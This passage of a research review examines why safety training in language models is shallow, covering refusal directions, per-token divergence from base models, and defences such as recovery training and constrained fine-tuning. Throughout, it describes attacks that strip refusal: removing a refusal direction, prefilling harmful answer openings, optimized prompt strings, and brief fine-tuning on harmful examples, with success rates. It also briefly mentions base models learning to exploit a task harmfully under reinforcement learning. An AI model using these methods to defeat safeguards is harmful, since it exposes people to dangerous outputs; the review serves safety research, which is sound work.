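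Other evidence supports the separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Cao and colleagues later found the same after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Some prompts that get past refusal weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal strong, and Zhao and colleagues used that remaining signal to build a detector. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive arguments, the detector built from Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained for the purpose. A company that runs its own model could use such a detector to block answers. The detector gives little protection to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave it out.

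### Whether one direction means late training

A trait can have a simple direction whether the model learned it early or late. Arditi and colleagues mention earlier work that found directions for truth, sentiment and humour, and learning about these helps a model predict ordinary text. The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o also seems to come from pretraining. The simplicity of the refusal direction therefore doesn't by itself show that refusal is superficial, though people who cite it in favour of earlier safety training often argue that it does.

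Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a different explanation for why refusal is so concentrated. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words. When a model trains on the first token of a refusal, the gradient (the quantity that tells training which way to change things) at the last layer is

g = −w + Wp

Here w is the list of numbers the model uses to score that token, and Wp is the average of these lists over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probability for each token. Training moves against the gradient, so the first term pulls the activations towards w. If every refusal begins with the same token, every harmful example pulls the activations towards the same w, whatever the request is about.

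Labunets measures the spread using stable rank, which is roughly the number of important directions in a set of changes. For the opening tokens, stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 10 if ten openings are equally common. The later layers and the model's existing predictions can distort this pattern, so Labunets also tested it by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. More varied openings generally went with more widely spread activations, and made refusal harder to remove with a single direction.

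The experiment used one small model and mostly artificial data. If the result holds more widely, developers could make refusal less concentrated by varying their post-training data, while putting identical refusals in pretraining might reproduce the weakness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes post-training that left each of three models with four to six effective refusal directions, so training late does not have to produce a single direction.

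Whether refusal first appears late in training depends on the model. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models. On average they refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat versions. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusal direction from the chat model also worked in the base model. Post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

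Both of those models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining data may have included its refusals. Readers also pointed out that Qwen's developers put instructions and answers into the next version's pretraining data, and may have done the same for this one. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data from before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. But it often refused bluntly or claimed not to understand, and removing the direction did not stop its refusals. They may have had a different source from the chat version's refusals.

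The Olmo models provide clearer evidence that the refusal direction forms late in training. Labubets found no working refusal direction in the OLMo 2 base model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction in Olmo 3 7B with the closest equivalent in its base model and got a cosine similarity of only 0.155. The base model's version stabilized towards the end of pretraining, but came no closer to the final direction.

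Reblitz-Richardson also tracked the directions that separate moral from neutral text. Their cosine similarity with the fully pretrained version was already 0.869 early in pretraining and reached 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training barely changed them. A similar rotation could explain some of the gap between the base model's refusal direction and the final one, but not all of it, since rotating by 40 degrees lowers the cosine similarity only to about 0.76, not to 0.155.

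This kind of evidence can easily lead readers to exaggerate how much a model understands. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report on 39 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace could separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, because particular words distinguished the two. When they reworded the test requests, the early scores fell from above 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reblitz-Richardson's classifier for moral content scored 100% on every saved version of the model, which may partly reflect similar clues. The stability of the moral directions is better evidence that something lasting formed during pretraining.

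### What was shallow

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from Olmo 3, the share of requests it refused fell from 25% to zero. Its score on moral judgements barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.73. The model could still judge right and wrong about as well, but it no longer refused requests as a result. In this model at least, the shallow part was the link from recognition to action rather than the recognition itself.

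Further tests suggest why the link was so easy to break. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests to see which parts affected refusal. In Olmo 3, refusal responded mainly to a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement drew on a wider range of moral content. However, the main test used only 42 pairs of requests, and a smaller comparison suggested that refusal in Llama 3.1 8B draws on broader moral content. It is still unknown whether refusal would be harder to remove if it drew on more of this content. *HARC* (2026) tries a related remedy, tying the harmfulness and refusal directions together in post-training, but it aims to resist hostile prompts rather than changes to the weights.

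Models already seem to learn to recognize harm largely during pretraining, which is the most awkward fact for the argument for starting safety training earlier. This ability survives the loss of refusal, but it does not by itself stop the model from answering. Using pretraining only to teach a model more about harm might therefore strengthen an ability that was already durable. The early training would have to teach the model to act on that recognition, and this habit would have to be harder to remove than one learned late.

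The base models in *Base LLMs refuse too* provide a small test of that last condition. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B had learned to refuse before their chat training, yet removing one direction almost completely stopped them from refusing. Learning to refuse early gave no visible protection in these two models, where the comparison is clearest. The same removal was less effective on LLaMA 1, though that was a weak model that sometimes repeated the request instead of answering it. The models probably learned these refusals by accident from their data, and a developer who taught them deliberately in pretraining might do better.

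## Token-by-token measurements: where in an answer safety training acts

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so researchers can measure at each token how far safety training has moved the model's probabilities from those of the base model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this for Llama-2 and Gemma models with 7 billion parameters. They found most of the change in the first few tokens and called this pattern "shallow safety alignment". They also altered the pattern in two ways and attacked the resulting models.

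### Measuring the change at each token

For each position in an answer, the researchers compared the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the request and the answer up to that point:

KL divergence = Σ p(aligned) × ln( p(aligned) / p(base) )

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the result is in units called nats. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two ways to continue, refusing and not refusing. If the base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and the safety-trained model does so 95% of the time, the divergence at the opening is

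0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.05) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.65 nats

If training moves a later choice only from 55% to 60%, the divergence there is

0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.55) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.45) ≈ 0.005 nats

The change at the opening is about 500 times larger.

Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so to study what safety training does partway through one, the researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards answer the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments. At each token of those answers, they compared what a safety-trained model and its base model would have written next. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the two models diverged much more in the first few tokens than later. Since safety-trained models almost never reach the later positions in a harmful answer by themselves, training has little opportunity to change what they would do there.

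KL divergence measures how much two models differ, but not which is safer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) add this caution in the conference version of the paper, where they also say that shallowness does not explain every weakness in safety training.

Another complication is that a base model and a chat model differ in everything post-training has taught, including how to sound like an assistant. Qi and colleagues mention earlier work by Bill Yuchen Lin and others, who found that the two kinds of model also become more alike further into answers that have nothing to do with safety. The fading may therefore be common to post-training in general. *ShallowDefend* (2026) shows how much the results depend on which models are compared. It trained a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. Both this model and an unaligned version in the same framework differed sharply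 from the base model starting at the first token, because the base model starts answering at once. The two versions differed from each other mainly during the assessment, most of all near the decision.

### What a refusal opening does to a base model

If safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer, a base model given the first words of a refusal should look safe without that training. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying those words and letting each base model write the rest. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

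| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no opening supplied, the safety-trained versions gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time, so giving the base models an opening of two to five words achieved most of the reduction in harmful answers that safety training did. The safety-trained models also used very few openings when answering the harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

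Text in which someone declines a request and then fulfils it is rare, so a base model learns in pretraining that a refusal usually continues once it has begun. *Base LLMs refuse too* found base models that sometimes refused unprompted. Here, even base models that usually complied could continue a refusal that had already begun, though they lacked the tendency to begin one.

### What a harmful opening does to a chat model

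The same dependence on the opening works against a safety-trained model. The probability of a harmful answer is

P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose a base model has a 90% chance of beginning an answer harmfully and, once it has, a 90% chance of continuing harmfully. If safety training cuts the first chance to 1% and leaves the second unchanged, the chance of a harmful answer falls from 81% to 0.9%, which looks excellent in an ordinary test. But if an answer has already begun harmfully, the chance of a harmful continuation is still 90%.

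Llama-2-7B-Chat did slightly better. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time. The figure rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and the next thirty-five added only about 15 percentage points. The model still avoided harmful content in more than 40% of cases after forty tokens, so its safety training, or something else it had learned, had some influence later in the answer.

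More recent models still seem to have this weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 tokens of a harmful answer reduced refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These rates are not directly comparable with those for Llama-2, because Zhang and colleagues searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases instead of having a judge assess whether the content was harmful.

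The position of the harmful text may matter less than the name "shallow" suggests. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that a short harmful passage can turn an answer harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. The paper attributes this to language models' tendency to continue in the direction the text is already going. In base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, both in refusals and in harmful answers.

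### Fine-tuning, one token at a time

Qi and colleagues then looked again at the finding that a small number of harmful examples can undo refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and tested it after every second update.

| Updates to the weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmful answers changed the model's probabilities most at the first few tokens. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the openings of these answers a very low probability, so those tokens produced the largest errors and the largest gradients. It gave the later tokens much higher probabilities. Fine-tuning therefore acted most strongly on the part of the answer where safety training had made most of its changes.

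The researchers found a similar imbalance with harmless data, which offers another explanation for the accidental damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients at the opening, which may disturb the refusal openings too. Most of the rise in attack success came in the first ten updates, which fits this explanation. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% after ten updates and was only 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, it was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% by the end.

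Qi and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. Unlike the explanations based on forgetting or on a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, it predicts that some of the damage should disappear if fine-tuning begins gently. One of their later experiments is relevant to this prediction.

### Teaching the model to recover

To test whether shallowness causes these weaknesses, the researchers first tried to make safety training reach further into the answer. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the plain refusal. In the other half, the training answer began with 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched to the refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own original answers to keep it as useful as before.

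The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, and attacks worked much less often. The optimized text in the table is a string that a search program adds to the request to make a compliant opening more likely. The researchers ran a new search against each model. For the sampling attack, they generated answers under many settings and counted only the worst one.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
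|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text in the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little ability. Its score on the MMLU exam rose from 46.3% to 46.6%, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

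This is good evidence that shallowness helps these attacks succeed, although the extra refusals in the training data may account for some of the gain. The optimized text still worked nearly a fifth of the time, so an attacker who can search for the right wording does not depend entirely on safety training being weak later in the answer.

The result also weakens the argument that if safety training is shallow, it came too late. Recovery training is itself post-training, and here it came after Meta had finished the model. The researchers could not add their examples to Meta's original safety training because that process is not public. Even so, a small amount of very late training changed the model's behaviour well beyond the opening of its answers, so late training does not have to be shallow in this sense.

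### Holding the opening in place

The other intervention left the model as it was and changed how someone fine-tunes it. If refusal depends on the first few tokens, then keeping their probabilities close to the original ones should preserve it, even when the training data is harmful. Qi and colleagues multiplied the usual gradient at each token by

weight = 2σ( β × ln( p(original) / p(new) ) )

Here p(original) and p(new) are the probabilities that the original and the partly fine-tuned model give to the token in the training data, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). When training starts, the two probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. As training makes the token more probable, the weight falls, and it falls faster when β is larger. When a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, the weight is about 0.02 with β = 2 but 0.89 with β = 0.1. The researchers set β at 0.5 for the first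 token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the later tokens almost freely.

The table compares attack success rates after ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary fine-tuning of the recovery-trained model, and fine-tuning constrained to preserve the opening of the answer.

| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Original model, opening held |
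|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% | 8.1% |
| Harmful examples with a trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 10.9% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated the accidental damage from harmless data, but it did not protect the model from deliberate attacks. After training on 100 harmful examples, the model still gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Safety that extends further into an answer can therefore be easy to train away, as Li and colleagues also found with their model that paused to judge its own text.

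Constraining the opening tokens worked far better, and varying β, which sets the strength of the constraint, supports the explanation. With β at 0.1 for every token, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 86.2%. With β at 2 for every token, the rate was only 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn anything new: after training on maths problems, it solved 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Constraining mainly the first five tokens kept most of the protection and still let the model solve 37.4%.

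The drop from 88.9% to 4.6% came only partly from the constraint, because those runs also began with smaller updates. Without the smaller early updates, the constrained model reached 29.1% on the harmful examples and 69.6% on the obedience examples. On the dialogue summaries, smaller early updates without any constraint lowered the rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, which is almost the whole improvement. This fits the idea that harmless data does much of its damage through large early updates.

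The method works only if the defender controls the training run. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers could impose the constraint, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it. The tests also did not supply the beginning of a harmful answer, so they do not show whether the model would still resist one after fine-tuning had changed its later tokens.

### Whether the pattern depends on the training method

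Other groups have since measured per-token divergence in other models, mostly to show that a new training method affects later tokens too. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) compared several methods. DPO mainly changed the first few tokens, while supervised fine-tuning with added recovery examples spread the change more evenly. Models with higher divergence also tended to resist harmful openings better.

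*FalseReject* (2025) reports that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained to reason about whether a request is really dangerous still diverged more from its base model at later tokens than the official chat version did. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a similar result for a method that rewards models for reasoning about safety. The divergence stayed high throughout answers to safety questions but low on general ones.

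Higher divergence does not prove greater safety, and the people who measured it had a method to promote. Still, the results and the recovery experiment both suggest that the shape of the curve depends on what the model practises in training. All of this training came after pretraining.

### A signal that persists late in an answer

Something related to safety remains beyond the opening of an answer, though a careless reader of the token-level results might conclude otherwise. The best evidence is *Any-Depth Alignment*, in which Zhang and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance and the University of Chicago, examined models' activations after hundreds or thousands of tokens of harmful text.

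Their method uses the markers that open the assistant's turn in a conversation. These normally come just before the answer, at the point where a chat model has learned to refuse. The researchers inserted the markers again partway through an answer and trained a simple probe on the activations there to detect whether the answer was harmful. Across several model families, the probe was right more than 99.5% of the time on conversations it hadn't been trained on. Probes trained on the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse. In Llama 3.1 8B, the signal at the markers was weak immediately after the request and became clearer as the answer went on.

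The researchers also tried the markers without a probe. They inserted the markers at intervals, let the model write a few more tokens, and stopped the answer if the model refused. The table shows how often each method stopped a harmful answer by Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens, with ranges across four sets of requests.

| Method | Share of harmful answers stopped |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 0% to 1.3% |
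| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Markers inserted, model continues | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Markers inserted, probe decides | 99.7% to 100% |

The recovery-trained models had lost much of their advantage by this point. Their training had included at most 100 tokens of harmful text, and at 500 tokens their refusal rate averaged about 40% across the models tested. The probe still worked at 2,500 tokens and rarely stopped harmless answers.

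The two approaches differed even more after fine-tuning. After 50 updates on Alpaca, the recovery-trained Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. After 1,000 Alpaca updates, the probe still detected more than 99% of harmful answers at 100 tokens. Even after training on harmful data, it detected about 90% of them in Gemma 2 and nearly all in Llama 2.

So a model can be writing a harmful answer while its activations clearly mark the answer as harmful. Zhao and colleagues and Cao and colleagues had found a lasting harmfulness signal in the request, and this finding extends theirs to text deep inside the answer. The claim that nothing lies deeper is false if it means that the model has no information about harm there, but the finding doesn't contradict it if it means that safety training rarely makes the model act on that information after the opening.

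The marker experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this narrower claim. Inserting the markers puts the model back at the start of a turn, and it refuses again, so the refusal still depends on being at the start of a turn.

The probe results need more caution. A probe success means only that an outside classifier flagged the text, so the near-perfect figures do not show that the model would have refused. The signal may not come from safety training either. A model that has read 500 tokens of harmful text has plenty of evidence that the text is harmful, and the probe did nearly as well on a DeepSeek reasoning model that often failed to refuse even when the researchers inserted the markers. Zhang and colleagues think that refusal training concentrates the signal at the markers, but pretraining may well have supplied most of what the probe detects. Testing the same probe on base models would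 help separate the effects of pretraining and refusal training.

Like Zhao and colleagues' detector, the method is mainly useful to companies that run their own models, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning start twice, first with the reasoning and then with the final answer. In principle, they can detect a harmful request while reasoning and switch to refusing before they answer. Researchers studying these models have mostly looked for where the decision to refuse becomes fixed, instead of repeating the comparison with a base model.

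Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated several lines of reasoning for each of 1,946 requests and several final answers for each line of reasoning. In all four open models they tested, answers that followed the same reasoning agreed with each other more than answers to the same request in general, so the reasoning affects the outcome. They then picked the 32 requests for which it made the most difference and checked how far into the reasoning the outcome settled. In a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, it often settled after one sentence. One opening sentence could lead to refusal every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance almost every time. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules, the outcome settled more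 gradually.

That contrast may not mean that better training produces real deliberation, because the two models also differ in size and the requests were unusual by design. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used a broader set of requests and found less deliberation, including in GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the activations held information that had not yet appeared in the text.

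Ri and colleagues also stopped the reasoning partway and generated several final answers from each point. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers that refuse. This equals 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, roughly the value when 19 answers in 20 agree. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the outcome.

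An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when reasoning was turned on. Three became more compliant, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse.

There is less agreement about where refusal fails in reasoning models with weak safeguards. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared DeepSeek's small reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful requests, the refusal signal dropped at the first token of the reasoning, though much less in one pair than in the others. Supplying a single safety-related word at that point reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. A refusal opening had a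 similar effect on the base models in 2024.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in poorly safeguarded models, including the same two from DeepSeek, the refusal signal stayed high throughout the reasoning and fell sharply only in the last few tokens before the final answer. Better safeguarded models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. Switching off a small set of attention heads that suppressed refusal brought the attack success rate below 10%.

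Yang and colleagues measured the signal using directions from the matching chat models, while Yin and colleagues used a classifier they trained on refusals and ordinary answers, so they may have measured different things. Both teams restored refusals by intervening where the signal dropped, so a reasoning model may have more than one point at which it can fail to act on what it has recognized.

These studies cover open models of modest size, and the leading closed models may behave differently. The studies also start from finished models. Ri and colleagues say it is unclear whether the early decision to refuse originates in pretraining or in later training. Settling this with token-by-token measurements would require comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

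## Theories of why late training changes so little

Safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer, and a little further training can undo it. Researchers have offered three main kinds of explanation. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge from pretraining, and later training only selects a style. Other researchers point to the training objective, which does little to change a model's behavior after the opening. According to a theory called elasticity, a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining because pretraining uses far more data. These explanations lead to different advice about whether safety training should start earlier.

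### Knowledge first, style later

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write in many ways, and a few good examples should be enough to teach it to write like an assistant.

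To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. People compared its answers to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

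Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. The resulting model still answered 80% of 30 sensitive requests safely, though only six of the ten with malicious intent. About a dozen examples can apparently teach a model a rough habit of refusing, just as ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis by comparing the models' word choices. They had Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model answer 1,000 requests and checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The words that conveyed facts were usually the same, and the tokens that differed were mostly stylistic,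 such as "Thank" and "However", or part of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. The base model ranked each token given the text the chat model had already written, so it benefited from the chat model's earlier choices. A single "cannot" can also reverse the meaning of an answer while leaving nearly every other token unchanged. But Lin and colleagues also got good answers from base models without further training, using a prompt with instructions and three example answers. With that prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B matched or beat their official chat versions.

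Later work found that fine-tuning can do more than set a style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B did much better at a particular task, such as school maths, after training on 1,000 examples of that task than after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier findings suggested.

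Part of the disagreement is about words. As *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out, nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. The paper replaces them with a length:

C(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score, given the model's weights

The program can contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt, so all three can be compared in bits. The shortest program is impossible to compute, so the measurements are upper limits on its length. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the accuracy of the larger Olmo 3 model, before post-training, on school maths from below 30% to 72.2%. This supports the hypothesis, since so short a program can hardly contain the mathematics.

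But getting the best performance out of a base model could take a much longer program. For SmolLM3 on the same maths test, it took one of about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had made the ability reachable with a far shorter program, which is more than a change of style. Some of this effect may have come from the post-training data, which included practice problems for the test.

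Researchers can apply the same measure to a dangerous task by asking how much a model's weights shorten the shortest program that performs it. If ten examples can undo refusal training, that training barely changes the answer, whereas keeping the knowledge out of pretraining might change it a lot. The hypothesis therefore gives developers a reason to filter dangerous knowledge early, but little reason to expect refusals taught early to last. If refusing is a style, later training can select a different style no matter when the model learned to refuse.

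### What the objective rewards

In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the language model wrote itself. Once the language model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would come after one. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two more causes. People usually refuse in their first sentence, so the training examples they write do too. The KL penalty for departing from the starting model also favours the smallest change that works, and changing the first few tokens is often enough.

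The same opening also earns a reward whatever the harmful request is about. Gu and colleagues confirmed that Llama-2-7B-Chat opens almost all its refusals with the same few words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests that such uniform answers make learning stop early. A model can match them by relying on superficial cues, and then no error remains from which it could learn what the request means. In mathematics the correct answers vary, so the error persists. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper isolates the cause it proposes.

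A small calculation shows how the objective can favour the opening. If p is the probability of a harmful opening and q the probability of a harmful continuation after one, training can lower the chance of a harmful answer, p × q, by changing the log-odds of either choice. The strength of the push on each is

opening: q × p(1 − p)

continuation: p × q(1 − q)

If p and q are both 90%, the two pushes are equal, at 0.081. Once training has cut p to 1%, the push on the opening is about 0.009 and the push on the continuation is about 0.0009, a tenth as large. If q is 100%, meaning that a harmful opening always leads to a harmful answer, there is no push on the continuation even at the start.

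Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proves a general version of this. Let hₜ be the harm one would expect from the whole answer after seeing its first t tokens. Then

gradient of expected harm = Σₜ E[ Cov( hₜ, ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens) ) ]

The covariance (how much two quantities vary together) is taken over the possible choices of token t. If every choice leaves the expected harm the same, that position adds nothing to the gradient. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the harm is fully determined, and shows that training to reduce harm gets no signal from later positions. If the opening determines most but not all of the harm, later positions give a weak signal.

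On this account, neither more data of the same kind nor better optimization will help. Young instead proposes changing the objective by starting the model's response with harmful text and penalizing the model for failing to turn back. A penalty of strength β raises the log-odds of turning back by β. With β = 5, a model that would have turned back 1% of the time does so about 60% of the time. But if the base model would have turned back only once in 10,000 times, the same penalty raises the rate to only about 1.5%. Pretraining could matter even if the objective is the main problem, because text in which harmful passages break off might make the model more likely to turn back before the penalty is applied.

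Young also expects deeper safety to reduce the model's fluency or knowledge somewhat, because the model must differ from the base model in more places. The loss may be small, since Llama-2's exam score did not fall after Qi and colleagues gave it recovery training that works similarly to Young's penalty. Ordinary answers rarely reach the positions where the model has changed.

The theory has no experimental support, and its simplest version treats each position as if it had its own weights. In a real model, all positions share weights, so training on the opening also changes predictions for later tokens. Young argues that these side effects are unrelated to harm. If so, a chat model could differ from its base model late in an answer and still be no better at stopping a harmful answer partway through. Researchers could check this by measuring both the difference and the ability to stop.

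### Why supervised training is also shallow

Supervised fine-tuning needs a different explanation, because the model trains on complete refusals that someone else wrote, and every token counts:

loss = −E[ Σₜ log P(token t | request, earlier tokens) ]

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026) that the form of this loss favours early tokens. They measure each position's influence on training by the size of its gradient, ‖∇ log P(token t | request, earlier tokens)‖, and give two reasons why it should shrink at later positions. Later tokens depend on a longer context, so their signal weakens as it passes through more attention computations. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so the computations behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while the last token contributes only its own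 term.

They then describe how problems in the opening spread:

error at position t = Σ (over i < t) KLᵢ × influence of position i on position t

KLᵢ is the divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model at position i. The influence of position i on token t is how strongly the token's probability responds to the activations at that position. If an attacker supplies a harmful opening, its influence adds up, and the later positions have had too little training to counteract it.

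This argument is not a proof, and it has two weaknesses. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss on long documents and teaches models to predict late tokens very well, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. The error formula also counts any departure from the base model as an error, although at the start of a response that departure is largely the effect of refusal training.

The experiments in the paper are more convincing than the derivation. Bach and colleagues identified tokens that the base model gave a higher probability than the chat model did, and lowered their probability while Llama 3.1 8B generated its answers. The success rate of a four-token harmful opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and the MMLU exam score fell from 68.0% to 66.8%. Training models to avoid such tokens also reduced the success rate of longer harmful openings, from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B but only from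 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Moving a model further from its base model late in an answer can evidently make it safer, regardless of why it had stayed close.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a simpler reason. Since a base model can already continue a refusal, the rest of the training example leaves little for training to correct. Suppose that after some point the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The paper proves that the gradient of the model's probabilities there is smaller than

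C × √(2ε)

where C is a constant. If ε is 0.02, the limit is a fifth of C. The result applies to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The measured probabilities were much lower, at around 0.5. That makes ε about 0.5 and the limit equal to C, so the theorem guarantees no reduction. The proof also assumes updates so small that the model cannot change much in total. The mechanism is still plausible and fits the earlier finding that gradients are largest at the opening, but the theorem guarantees it only for text that the base model can predict almost perfectly.

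Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can protect safety training as well as limit it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) notes that this kind of reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model already produces. In one test environment, the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B learned to exploit the task in harmful ways, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. This protection does not extend to fine-tuning on harmful examples, because the attacker supplies the behaviour.

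### Elasticity and the size of the datasets

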